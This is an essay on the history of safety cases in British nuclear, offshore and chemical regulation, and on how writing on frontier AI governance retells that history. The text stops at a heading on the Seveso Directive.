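# How writing on frontier AI governance retells the history of safety cases

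## What a safety case is and the standard account of its origin

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system or site is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain write safety cases, and regulators examine them. In recent years researchers, government bodies and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Their proposals often include a history of safety cases that centres on the July 1988 fire that killed 167 men on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and on Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry.

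*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. AISI, the British government's AI safety and security institute, starts from a similar definition in a Ministry of Defence standard, which also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

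### An invented example

Suppose an operator wants to start producing gas on a platform where sixty people will live. One claim in its safety case is that a gas leak in the compressor room will not reach the living quarters.

The operator reasons that detectors will pick up a leak within ten seconds, that valves will shut off the flow within another twenty, and that a sealed wall will hold back the small amount of gas already in the room. It cites the results of forty trials of the detectors and valves, and a test in which engineers released a harmless tracer gas in the compressor room and measured none at the air intake of the quarters. It states that the argument holds only for the present pipework and for winds no stronger than those on the day of the test.

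All of these results could be accurate and the claim still false. If the crew props open a door in the sealed wall during maintenance, fast valves may not be enough. An inspector who has the argument can see that it depends on the wall staying sealed and ask who makes sure of that, but one with only the test log has no particular reason to think about the door. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a checklist of good practices in the same way. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and the reader should presume the system unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

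### Who writes it, who reviews it and what it decides

The operator writes the case. Wilkinson (2002), then an offshore safety official in the Australian government, gives two reasons in *Safety Cases*: those who create a risk should manage it, and only the operator knows the installation well enough to do the analysis. He adds that the workforce should take part, because the people on the platform know what happens there in practice, as the maintenance crew in the example would know about the door.

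A regulator then reviews and challenges the case. In the example, British law makes the start of production depend on that review. Under the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before it starts operating, and it may not operate until the competent authority has accepted the case. For oil and gas, that authority is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, acting jointly with a government minister. The joint body is now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*.

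Buhl and colleagues describe a similar sequence for frontier AI. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the company's board or a regulator makes a decision, such as whether to release the model. One body can both review and decide, as the offshore regulator does.

### A regime, a document and a diagram

People use "safety case" loosely to mean a body of law, a set of papers or a drawing. The differences matter when someone claims that safety cases work.

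A safety case regime is a body of law in which an operator must submit a safety case to a regulator that can refuse it, inspect against it and enforce it. Under the current offshore regulations, which date from 2015, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks, and taken or planned suitable measures to control them. Once the authority accepts the case, the operator must follow the procedures in it and can be prosecuted for failing to do so. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years. If the authority orders revisions and does not accept them, it may suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating. Wilkinson observes that an accepted description of how an operator will run its plant "becomes the law" for that plant, and he insists that such a system needs a competent and independent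 regulator with adequate powers.

The operator submits the safety case to the regulator and, ideally, also uses it. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the term to all the documentation behind a demonstration of safety. In its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), ONR expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Wilkinson reports that the cases for some older nuclear installations ran to thousands of separate documents. ONR says the primary purpose of a safety case is to give the operator the information it needs to manage the facility safely, so regulators are not the main audience.

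Wilkinson goes further and says the main benefit comes from preparing the case. He describes a platform from the 1970s whose operator, while writing its safety case, noticed excessive lengths of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. The modifications cost about £6 million. By contrast, the Nimrod Review of a Royal Air Force crash uses the phrase "paper safety" for documents that show compliance without making the system any safer.

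European and British law requires a related document, the safety report, for hazardous industrial sites on land, such as chemical works. Wilkinson uses "safety case" for both. Keeping the terms apart makes the history easier to follow, because the two requirements were introduced at different times and under different laws.

The diagram lays out the argument on a page. Engineers call a method for doing this a structured argument notation. Two examples are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which both have roots in software and defence engineering. For the invented platform, the top box would contain the claim about the living quarters. Lines would run down to smaller claims about the detectors, the valves and the wall, and from those to the test reports. A missing or weak link is easier to spot in such a diagram than in two hundred pages of prose.

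A diagram has no legal force by itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation does not prescribe the format of a safety case, so British nuclear law does not depend on any particular notation. An AI company can draw a careful diagram for its own board in a country where no regulator can reject it. If a regime with inspectors and powers of suspension reduces accidents, that is weak evidence that a diagram is useful without them.

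### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

The history that writers on AI borrow centers on a contrast between two styles of regulation. Prescriptive regulation states the specific measures a firm must take, while goal-setting regulation states the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Wilkinson complains that people in the field use these terms constantly but mean different things by them, and he gives an example of each style from British factory law.

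His prescriptive example comes from the 1965 rules on power presses, machines that cut or shape metal by forcing a tool down onto it. After anyone had set the tools on a press, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A later version of the rule survives in *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* and shows how detailed such rules can be. The employer must ensure that nobody uses a press after the fourth hour of a working period unless a person appointed in writing has inspected and tested every guard and protection device in position on it. That person must sign a certificate with the date and time, which the employer keeps at or near the press. A visiting factory inspector can quickly check whether the certificate exists.

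Wilkinson reports that many people believed the 1965 rules, together with effective enforcement by the factory inspectors, had dramatically reduced power-press accidents. He doubts that anyone did detailed research to separate the causes, but he thinks the rules would have achieved less without an active inspectorate.

His example of goal-setting is the duty that every dangerous part of machinery "shall be securely fenced". He quotes the *Factories Act 1961*, but the same words appear in the *Factories Act 1937*, and Wilkinson traces the duty back to the early 1900s. The law left factory owners to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. An inspector who disagreed had to argue about whether a part was dangerous and whether the fence was secure.

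The example is mixed. Fencing is a means, and a rule that named only the result would have required that machinery injure nobody. But the full section of the Act loosens the requirement by exempting parts whose position or construction makes them as safe as a fence would. Prescription and goal-setting are probably better understood as two ends of a scale, with most real rules somewhere between them.

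Goal-setting rules can also exist without safety cases. A factory owner could comply with the fencing duty without sending an inspector a written argument. Safety case regimes also have prescriptive features, as Wilkinson points out, but the operator writes the detailed procedures and the regulator enforces them.

Writers on AI governance usually say "goal-based", or distinguish principles from rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to frontier AI. They give the example of a high-level principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and of a specific rule that requires evaluating systems for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol.

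### How safe is safe enough

In British safety law, the usual standard for meeting a goal is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and made the operator responsible for showing the disproportion.

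HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for the regulator's own staff, gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. The test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because an operator may have to adopt a measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth in money. HSE adds that the words "reasonably practicable" allow it to set goals instead of prescribing solutions, but require everyone involved to use judgement.

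Wilkinson describes a real case similar to the invented one. On an offshore gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block. A quantitative risk assessment, which uses data on equipment failures to estimate the likelihood and consequences of accidents, indicated that the risk did not justify any changes, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise. Strengthening the blast walls and pipeline supports and adding an automatic system for releasing pressure counted as reasonably practicable, while moving the pipe or building a separate accommodation platform did not.

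Safety case writers can also set a fixed numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. In a sketch of a case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that a case of this form would be adequate.

### The standard account

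All this law is meant to prevent major accidents. A major accident is a fire, explosion, release, collision or crash that could kill many people at once, rather than an everyday workplace injury such as a fall or a crushed finger. The legal definition offshore, set by the 2015 regulations, is wider and includes a fire or explosion that had a significant potential to cause death or serious injury, even if no one was hurt. The number of major accidents therefore depends on the definition used.

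The history that supports the case for safety cases can be set out as four claims, under the name of the standard account:

1. Prescriptive rules governed hazardous industry, and they failed.
2. Piper Alpha exposed the failure.
3. The Cullen inquiry introduced safety cases and goal-setting regulation.
4. Major accidents then fell.

The inference drawn from these four claims is that governments should regulate frontier AI in the same way. Lawmakers would set goals, developers would argue that their systems meet them, and someone with authority would accept or reject the argument. The inference also depends on the assumption that a method for oil platforms will carry over to software that millions of people can use for almost anything.

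Few texts state the whole standard account. Its parts are spread across several decades of writing, much of it from the offshore industry and its regulators. Allison (1995), then chief executive of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, described the new regime, with its flexible goal-setting law, as "a radical shift from the preceding prescriptive regime". Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* traces both the safety case requirement and the goal-setting regulations that support it to Cullen's recommendations. The trade publication OE Digital presents goal-setting as Britain's reaction to Piper Alpha. It also reports that 76% of the oil and gas professionals who responded to a survey considered goal-setting the most effective way to improve safety performance, though the survey recorded their opinions rather than accident numbers.

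People used the history to recommend the British model elsewhere well before AI writers took it up. Paterson recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, people called for the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore rules with something closer to the British regime. Unlike the later proposals for AI, this one applied the model within the same industry.

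The AI papers take safety cases further from the industries where they began, often with less historical detail. Buhl and colleagues, for example, attribute the move away from design rules to accidents in general between the 1960s and the 1980s. Still, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out, the use of safety cases in other safety-critical settings is a large part of the justification for using them in AI.

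## Nuclear licensing after the Windscale fire, 1957–1975

Britain's nuclear industry had site licences, government inspectors and written safety submissions well over a decade before the Piper Alpha disaster. The reform that produced them followed a fire in October 1957 at Windscale, in north-west England, where two reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public corporation that Parliament created in 1954, ran the reactors.

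### The fire and the inquiries

The fire broke out in Pile No. 1, a graphite reactor with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. Air cooled the core and left through a chimney nearly 400 feet high. The graphite stored energy as neutrons displaced its atoms, and the operators routinely heated it to release that energy. In a release that began on 7 October, some sections kept their energy, so the operators heated the pile again. Batten recounts in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* that the temperature rose faster than the operators expected. A fuel canister burst, and the exposed uranium caught fire in the cooling air.

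Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, explains that the operators turned on fans to cool the core, but the air fed the flames. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, they turned water on the fire at 8.55 a.m. on 11 October and had it under control later that morning. Hampshire thinks the water failed and shutting off the fans put the fire out. Filters at the top of the chimney caught a significant part of the radioactivity. The physicist Sir John Cockcroft had recommended them, and engineers had mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". Enough radioactivity still escaped that the Atomic Energy Authority had to compensate local farmers for discarded milk.

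The Authority's chairman set up the first inquiry, appointing a committee under Sir William Penney that sat at the works from 17 to 25 October. The committee interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and submitted its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* to the same chairman. On 8 November the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons that the Authority had drawn his attention to deficiencies in its organisation. He had asked Sir Alexander Fleck to chair three further committees to recommend remedies and evaluate the technical data (Hansard, 1957). Batten quotes Lorna Arnold, the historian of the accident, who identifies one such deficiency: the Authority had no established procedures, understood across the organisation, for dealing with a major accident.

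By July 1958 the Authority was strengthening its own Safety Branch on Fleck's advice, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1958). In January the MP Arthur Palmer had asked whether the government was considering an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. Reginald Maudling replied for the government that the Authority should study Fleck's health and safety report first (Hansard, 1958). Two weeks later, on 10 February, the government announced that it would license and inspect reactors on land.

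Macmillan had also assured the Commons that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations then being built for the electricity boards. The new law nevertheless applied mainly to those stations and did not cover Windscale.

### The Acts of 1959 and 1965

Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, presented the licensing Bill to the House of Lords in November 1958. He said its two main purposes were to let ministers control safety by licence and to make operators compensate anyone harmed by radioactivity, whether or not the operators had been negligent (Hansard 1958). The Bill capped a licensee's liability at £5 million per accident. Mills considered this ample, since claims from Windscale had come to less than £100,000.

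Lord Wilmot, speaking for the opposition, thought the Bill was premature. He said the government expected hardly any applicants outside the public sector, and that Parliament was limiting damages before anyone knew how large the damage could be. In the Commons, Maudling argued that planning controls and the existing atomic energy laws did not give a regular assurance that reactors met the highest safety standards. Sir Frank Soskice replied in the same debate (Hansard, 1959) that an Act of 1946 already let the government license atomic plant, and he wanted to know what was wrong with that power before Parliament added another.

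Parliament passed the Bill as the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959. The new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate needed people who understood reactors, and Maudling acknowledged that the Authority had the greatest pool of such knowledge. The first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had been an army engineer and had then worked for the Authority, according to Hansard (1959). In 1960 ministers appointed a Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee to advise them on their duties under the Act. Fleck chaired it, according to Hansard (1960), and its members included Cockcroft and Joslin. Some of the men who oversaw the civil power stations had therefore come from the Authority, which they had no power to license.

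The better-known Act of 1965 changed little about safety. An amending Bill of 1964 dealt mainly with liability and international conventions. The minister who introduced it told the Commons that it did not depart significantly from the 1959 Act on safety licensing (Hansard, 1964). The 1965 Act then combined the earlier legislation, repealed nearly all of it and carried over existing licences.

### How a licence worked

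Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, anyone other than the Authority who wanted to install or operate a reactor needed a site licence from the minister. Only a company or other corporate body could hold a licence, and the holder could not transfer it. The minister could order an applicant to notify local councils, river authorities and other public bodies, which then had three months to comment. Applications from the electricity boards for power stations were exempt from this step.

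When granting a licence, the minister had to attach whatever conditions seemed "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". These could cover the design, siting, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant, radiation monitoring, and preparations for an accident. The minister could add, change or cancel conditions at any time, or revoke the licence. The licensee had to post the conditions on the site where workers could read them. Breaking a condition was a crime for both the licensee and any worker responsible, punishable by up to five years in prison.

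Inspectors could enter a site at any reasonable time, carry out tests, and demand information and documents about its use. Obstructing an inspector was a crime. A licensee had to report certain dangerous occurrences at once, and the minister could order a public inquiry into them.

The minister largely decided what the licence conditions required. One condition might require a licensee to shut down its reactor every two years and inspect particular welds, a rule as exact as those for power presses. Another might require the licensee to make adequate arrangements for inspecting welds, and let it decide what those were. The Act allowed both, so it did not itself make nuclear regulation either prescriptive or goal-setting. According to HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, some modern conditions impose specific duties, but most require the licensee to devise and carry out adequate arrangements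 of its own.

One duty in the 1965 Act specified only a result. The licensee had to ensure that no occurrence involving nuclear matter on its site caused injury to anyone or damage to other people's property. This was closer to pure goal-setting than the old factory duty to fence dangerous machinery. But the remedy for a breach was compensation after the harm, so an inspector had nothing to check beforehand under this duty.

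Under the Act, an applicant for a licence had to satisfy a minister with wide discretion but did not have to submit any particular safety document. The minister's inspectors could ask a licensee for whatever papers they needed. A practice of written safety submissions could therefore develop without Parliament voting to require it.

### Why the Atomic Energy Authority was exempt

The exemption appears in the first line of the 1965 Act, which forbids any person "other than the Authority" to operate a reactor without a licence. Mills had given the Lords several reasons for it in 1958. The Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would need far closer daily contact with it than with a commercial power station, and the government would have to hire many more inspectors or accept delays to research. The inspectors would also have to be as expert in advanced research as the Authority's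 scientists, which ministers thought unnecessary and perhaps impracticable. The Authority also already had an absolute legal duty to prevent injury from its radioactivity, and it was carrying out Fleck's recommendations.

Maudling made the argument from expertise more bluntly in the Commons. "Its people know most about this thing," he said of the Authority, and it seemed "rather pointless" to subject them to licensing. He summed up the problem as *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), using a question that is usually a call for oversight to explain why nobody could oversee the Authority.

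His argument applies best to novel research reactors. An inspector who cannot follow an experiment cannot say much about its dangers, and in 1959 few people outside the Authority could have followed its experiments. But the Windscale piles had been producing plutonium since 1950 and 1951, and the fire began during a routine operation. An outside inspector could have asked whether written procedures existed for heating the graphite, or for an accident, without the expertise of the Authority's physicists.

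Instead of requiring the Authority to hold a licence, the government said the Prime Minister would direct it to follow the licensing department's codes of practice "so far as practicable" and to keep the department informed. The Authority owed compensation for nuclear damage as though it held a licence. It also kept some regulatory power, because under the 1965 Act anyone else who wanted to extract plutonium or enrich uranium for research needed a permit from either a government department or the Authority.

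The exemption ended in stages. According to a report in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International on the inspectorate's fortieth anniversary, the first stage came in 1970, when a new company, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd, took over the Authority's production and reprocessing work, and fuel processing came under the Act. The government removed the Authority's own exemption only in the 1990s, then ended the exemption for the atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield in 1997.

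### Farmer's curve

The UK Atomic Energy Authority was exempt from licensing, but one of its safety specialists, F. R. Farmer, made an influential proposal in 1967. He suggested judging a reactor's safety by how often it might release radioactivity and how much it would release each time.

Ministers had already run into the problem Farmer was addressing. Maudling told the Commons in 1959 that experts found a major nuclear disaster "inconceivable" but could not guarantee that it was impossible. If engineers ignore all such accidents, their design has no protection against them, but if they must prevent every accident that is physically possible, they can never finish. Farmer gave each accident an estimated frequency and demanded lower frequencies for larger releases.

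His proposal is a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the size of a release, for example in curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, which the wind carried over farms near Windscale. The vertical axis shows how often a release of that size may occur. Both scales go up in multiples of ten, and the line slopes downwards. Engineers work out how a reactor could fail, estimate the frequency and release size of each failure, and mark it on the graph. If a mark lies above the line, they have to make that failure rarer or its release smaller. The line does not specify a method, so they may use better valves, a second cooling system or a stronger building.

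Two points on such a line, with invented numbers, show how it works. Suppose the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years of reactor operation. If the allowed frequency fell in proportion to the size of the release, a release 100 times larger, 100,000 curies, would be allowed once in 100,000 years. Both points would then average one curie a year. A steeper line reflects the judgement that one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total release. With a slope of −1.5 on the graph's scales, for instance, the larger release must be 1,000 times rarer, because 100 to the power of 1.5 is 1,000. The line would allow it only once in a million years, an average of a tenth of a curie a year.

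The method bears on where to put reactors. In later calculations for a reactor that met Farmer's line, the highest risk to any one person was negligible compared with the risks of everyday life. Moving the reactor from a partly built-up site to a remote one reduced the probability of a given degree of harm by less than a factor of ten. If those figures are right, a regulator can improve safety more by requiring a better reactor than by requiring a more remote site.

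The curve's weakness is that nobody can observe the frequencies of rare accidents. Twenty reactors would need 50,000 years to accumulate a million reactor-years, so engineers have to calculate the frequencies from the failure rates of individual parts and from assumptions about how they fail together. An accident that no one thought of does not appear on the graph. Separate failures can also each fall below the line and still add up to a large total risk. The numerical threshold that Buhl and colleagues sketch for frontier AI is in effect one point on such a curve, with deaths in place of curies. It has the same weakness, and AI developers have no equivalent of the decades of failure records for valves and pumps.

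### Safety reports and published principles

A dispute in the early 1970s produced a document closer to the modern safety case. Laurence Williams, then chief inspector, described the dispute at the anniversary conference in 1999. The inspectorate had stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool, in north-east England, because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, a great deal of money. The utility feared that inspectors would make more demands late in construction. According to Nuclear Engineering International, that concern led to the pre-construction preliminary safety report, an account of a plant's safety written before building starts.

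If this account is right, the document came about as much because a utility wanted to avoid expensive surprises as because of any accident. The account relies on what the inspectorate remembered more than twenty years later, and the inspectorate had an interest in portraying itself as firm from early on. Still, the account explains why an operator might welcome a written safety submission, because the operator can learn of a regulator's objections before the plant is built.

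The inspectorate published its Safety Assessment Principles later. Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, dates them to 1979, while the account in Nuclear Engineering International points to the 1980s. The principles set out what inspectors look for, and each licensee works out its own engineering and risk assessment procedures to satisfy them.

One reason not to publish detailed design rules was that reactors varied. British regulation had developed around gas-cooled designs, and the inspectorate then had to decide whether an American pressurised-water reactor could meet British requirements. A detailed rule for one type may make no sense for the other, but a principle, such as having several independent barriers against an accident, can apply to both. Another reason, Brookes-Mann suggests, is that licensees who devise their own procedures have to understand them instead of just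 following a checklist.

He also gives a less principled explanation for the lack of an approved code of practice for nuclear safety cases. The industry was publicly owned for more than thirty years after 1965, so the regulator and the licensees were both parts of the state and arguably did not need one. The flexible system of later decades also does not seem to have been what ministers originally planned. Mills and Maudling both expected the licensing department to write codes of practice, and Soskice assumed that the licence conditions would in time become comprehensive.

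Flexibility also has a drawback for new licensees. Brookes-Mann points out that they have no guarantee their approach is acceptable until they have submitted a safety case, while established firms can copy what the regulator approved before. He also finds the principles more prescriptive about engineering, where they set clear expectations for reliability and backup systems, than about the method of risk assessment.

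### Whether the safety case dates from 1965

None of the thirty sections of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 uses the phrase "safety case" or requires an equivalent document. Writers still often trace the safety case to the Act. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, describes the concept as "stemming from the Nuclear Installations Act (1965)", and the date recurs in engineering and AI papers.

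The modern requirement comes from Licence Condition 14, one of 36 standard conditions, which covers the safety documentation that a licensee must have before it operates a facility. Brookes-Mann describes the resulting safety case as a demonstration that all radiological risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The 1965 Act gives the regulator the power to write licence conditions, and the regulator can change them without a new Act. Brookes-Mann writes instead that the Act itself "stipulates" the conditions, which may help to explain the popular date.

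"Introduced in 1965" is therefore wrong if it means that Parliament required safety cases that year. It is more defensible as a date for the power behind today's requirement, but that power goes back to 1959. The pre-construction safety report came in the early 1970s, and the published principles at the end of that decade or later. All of this happened before Piper Alpha, so Cullen introduced safety cases, at most, to the offshore industry.

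It is unclear when a licence condition first required a safety case. Brookes-Mann describes Condition 14 as it stood in 2017 but gives no starting date, and neither does the inspectorate's anniversary history. It is just as unclear when the term first appeared in print. Nuclear Engineering International uses "safety case" in 1999 in describing the assessment principles, but that does not show what engineers called their submissions in the 1960s.

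## Safety reports for hazardous sites on land, 1972–1984

Nuclear power stations had their own licensing law, but chemical works and other factories remained under general workplace law. On 29 May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee to review that law under Lord Robens, who had chaired the nationalised coal industry. She asked it to examine the protection of people at work and of the public near industrial sites. The committee took two years and received written evidence from 183 organisations and individuals. Wilkinson points out that the review was planned and not a response to a disaster. The committee's members regretted that so much British safety law had followed disasters.

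### The complaint about detailed law

The Robens committee's first complaint in *Safety and Health at Work* (1972) was that there was too much law. It counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of supporting rules. Some of the rules dealt with making felt hats and cutting files by hand, and one set covered a lead-making process that nobody used any more. New factory regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to final version. Yet about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, such as hospitals and schools.

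Five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the work in England alone. At Dudgeons Wharf in London, a factory inspector was unsure which set of rules applied to the demolition of some empty oil tanks. The question was still unresolved two weeks later, when there was an explosion. The committee did not claim that confusion over the rules had caused it.

Its deeper objection was that a mass of detailed rules encouraged employers and workers to treat safety as the inspectors' business. The members thought apathy was the single most important reason for accidents, and they doubted that more rules would help. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents, the inspectors could clearly attribute only 50 to breaches of regulations. They linked most to untidy sites, habits of work and human error.

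This evidence is about everyday injuries, which are not the main concern of a safety case, and it doesn't show that detailed rules had failed. In factories, the yearly rate of fatal accidents fell from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, though better medicine and technology probably contributed. After the power-press rules of 1965 came in, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee accepted this as strong, if not conclusive, evidence that such rules could work. It worried that the old approach had reached diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than the standard account's "prescription failed".

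### General duties and the Act of 1974

The committee wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system". A new Act would begin with the basic duties of employers and employees. Employers, for example, would have to provide safe premises, safe equipment and trained staff. Where practicable, regulations would state objectives and leave methods to codes of practice, which are easier to revise. The committee's working example came from a 1906 Act on air pollution, which required factories to use the "best practicable means" of preventing offensive smoke and gases. The chief inspector published the standards that would normally satisfy this duty.

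Inspectors would still have an important role. The committee proposed a single national authority whose inspectors could issue notices ordering improvements or stopping dangerous work. It would reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, because cases took a long time to prepare and the available fines had little effect on large firms. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), by an Australian lawyer, cites this passage to support criminal penalties for employers who withhold wages. People can therefore use the same report to argue for tougher enforcement or for less of it.

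Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act in July 1974. It gave nearly all workers legal protection. It also created the Health and Safety Commission, which made policy and included representatives of employers and unions. HSE became the Commission's operating arm. As Risktec notes, the Act does not require a safety case. Older detailed rules stayed in force until ministers replaced them.

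### The argument over the "Robens philosophy"

In *Accidents and Apathy*, the historian Sirrs (2015) explains why self-regulation appealed to the government at the time. Reported factory accidents rose by 15% between 1958 and 1961, then by almost a third in a single year, to 268,648 in 1964. Better reporting accounted for some of the increase, since surveys had shown that factories failed to report about 40% of notifiable accidents. Ministers also worried about low productivity and the cost of lost working days. The Factory Inspectorate had long preferred persuasion to prosecution, and its leaders believed that engineering safeguards had already prevented most of the accidents they could.

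Sirrs also gives evidence against relying on goodwill. For years the government urged firms to set up safety committees voluntarily, with disappointing results. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour threatened to legislate, and within three years the number of committees rose by 69%, from 5,826 to 9,847. Castle introduced a Bill to give unions the right to appoint safety representatives, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 1970 election. The Robens committee then sided with employers, who argued that compulsion would undermine voluntary efforts, and proposed only a general duty to consult workers. Unions gained the right to appoint representatives in 1977.

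Critics attacked the report from the start. According to Hansard (1973), one MP said that anyone who had spent a fortnight in a steelworks or car plant could have told the committee as much in ten minutes. Sirrs quotes Patrick Kinnersly, who called the supposed common interest of employers and workers in preventing accidents "a dangerous myth". The legal scholar Robert Baldwin thought the committee had an almost "starry-eyed" view of rules and enforcement. Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that its philosophy became a blueprint for deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s. They think a system that relies on employers, unions and the state cooperating breaks down if one of them stops doing its part, for example if budget cuts prevent HSE from enforcing the law. Brodie (2025), a review of *Work and Health*, praises the book's account of "stark deficiencies" in the British system.

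Sirrs replies that critics have judged the report by what regulation ought to be and neglected the conditions in which the committee worked. He adds that the report held managers at least as responsible for accidents as workers. His account helps explain why self-regulation was persuasive in 1972, but it doesn't show whether self-regulation worked. Esbester (2014), in *The Health and Safety at Work Act, 40 years on*, defends the Act against critics on the other side, who wanted to abolish HSE as a "nanny state" body. He argues that the state has a vital role in restraining firms that profit by neglecting safety. The British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system* quotes David Ashton, a former deputy chief executive of HSE, who thinks the Act's flexibility has made it "mostly future-proof".

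Much of the dispute is about whether employers will regulate themselves without a credible threat from the state, and the history of the safety committees suggests that many will not.

### Stricter controls for the most dangerous sites

The Robens committee did not want to leave the most dangerous sites to self-regulation. It warned that industry was storing explosive and flammable materials on a scale "undreamed of even a decade ago". In September 1970 a fire at a gas depot in a built-up part of London had sent burning containers flying into nearby houses. The law had not kept up with the danger. Home Office inspectors closely watched even quite small explosives factories, while very small local councils might license huge petroleum installations. With few exceptions, a factory could introduce a new process or substance without telling the Factory Inspectorate.

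The committee proposed licences for particularly hazardous installations, powers to require approval before a firm introduced a new type of plant, and a specialist unit in the national inspectorate to deal with major hazards. It wanted to use licensing selectively, partly because people might come to think that the licensing authority, and not the firm, was primarily responsible for controlling the risk. The committee therefore wanted more state control of major hazards, even though it wanted fewer detailed rules for ordinary workplaces. Histories that mention only self-regulation leave out the recommendations closest to a safety case regime.

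### The explosion at Flixborough

Two years later a chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England, blew up. Its owner, Nypro, made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. Dutch State Mines held 55% of the company, and the National Coal Board, which Robens had once chaired, held the rest. Since an expansion completed in 1972, the works had used a process in which hot cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, flowed under pressure through a row of six reactors.

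Chemistry World recounts that in March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and connected the fourth and sixth with a temporary pipe. Robert Skelton of the University of Cambridge told the magazine that the layout was sketched in chalk on the workshop floor.

The pipe was 20 inches wide, narrower than the old 28-inch connectors, and had a step in it because the openings it joined were at different heights. Flexible metal bellows connected it to the reactors at each end. The pressure inside pushed on the two ends along different lines, which tended to turn the pipe and distort the bellows, so it needed firm support. According to Hansard (1975), the court of inquiry concluded that the pipe was inadequately supported, and that it ruptured and released the cloud of vapour that exploded.

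The court's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), puts the explosion at about 4.53 p.m. on Saturday 1 June 1974. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, injured 36 others on the site, and damaged 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been at work on a weekday.

The court also found that Nypro had not replaced its works engineer, who had left early in the year. The man coordinating the engineering department in the meantime had mainly electrical qualifications. After the works engineer left, nobody on site had enough mechanical engineering expertise and authority to handle complex problems and insist on the necessary measures. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* adds that the plant's designers and builders had not considered that a major disaster could happen instantaneously.

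Flixborough is hard to describe as a failure of prescriptive regulation, because Britain had no specific regulations for major industrial hazards. A safety report that described only the plant as designed might not have prevented the accident, because the bypass changed the plant, just as the propped-open door changed the invented platform. A report would have helped only if it had included a procedure for checking modifications and Nypro had followed it.

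Later accounts also confuse the order of events. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the Health and Safety at Work Act among the new laws that followed from the lessons of Flixborough. But ministers were already consulting on legislation for the 1973–74 session in October 1972 (Hansard, 1972). According to the University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50*, the Conservatives introduced the legislation and Labour passed it, so it was under way before Labour took office in March 1974. Wilkinson makes the opposite mistake by placing the explosion shortly after the creation of HSE, which did not exist until later.

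### From the expert committee to the Seveso Directive

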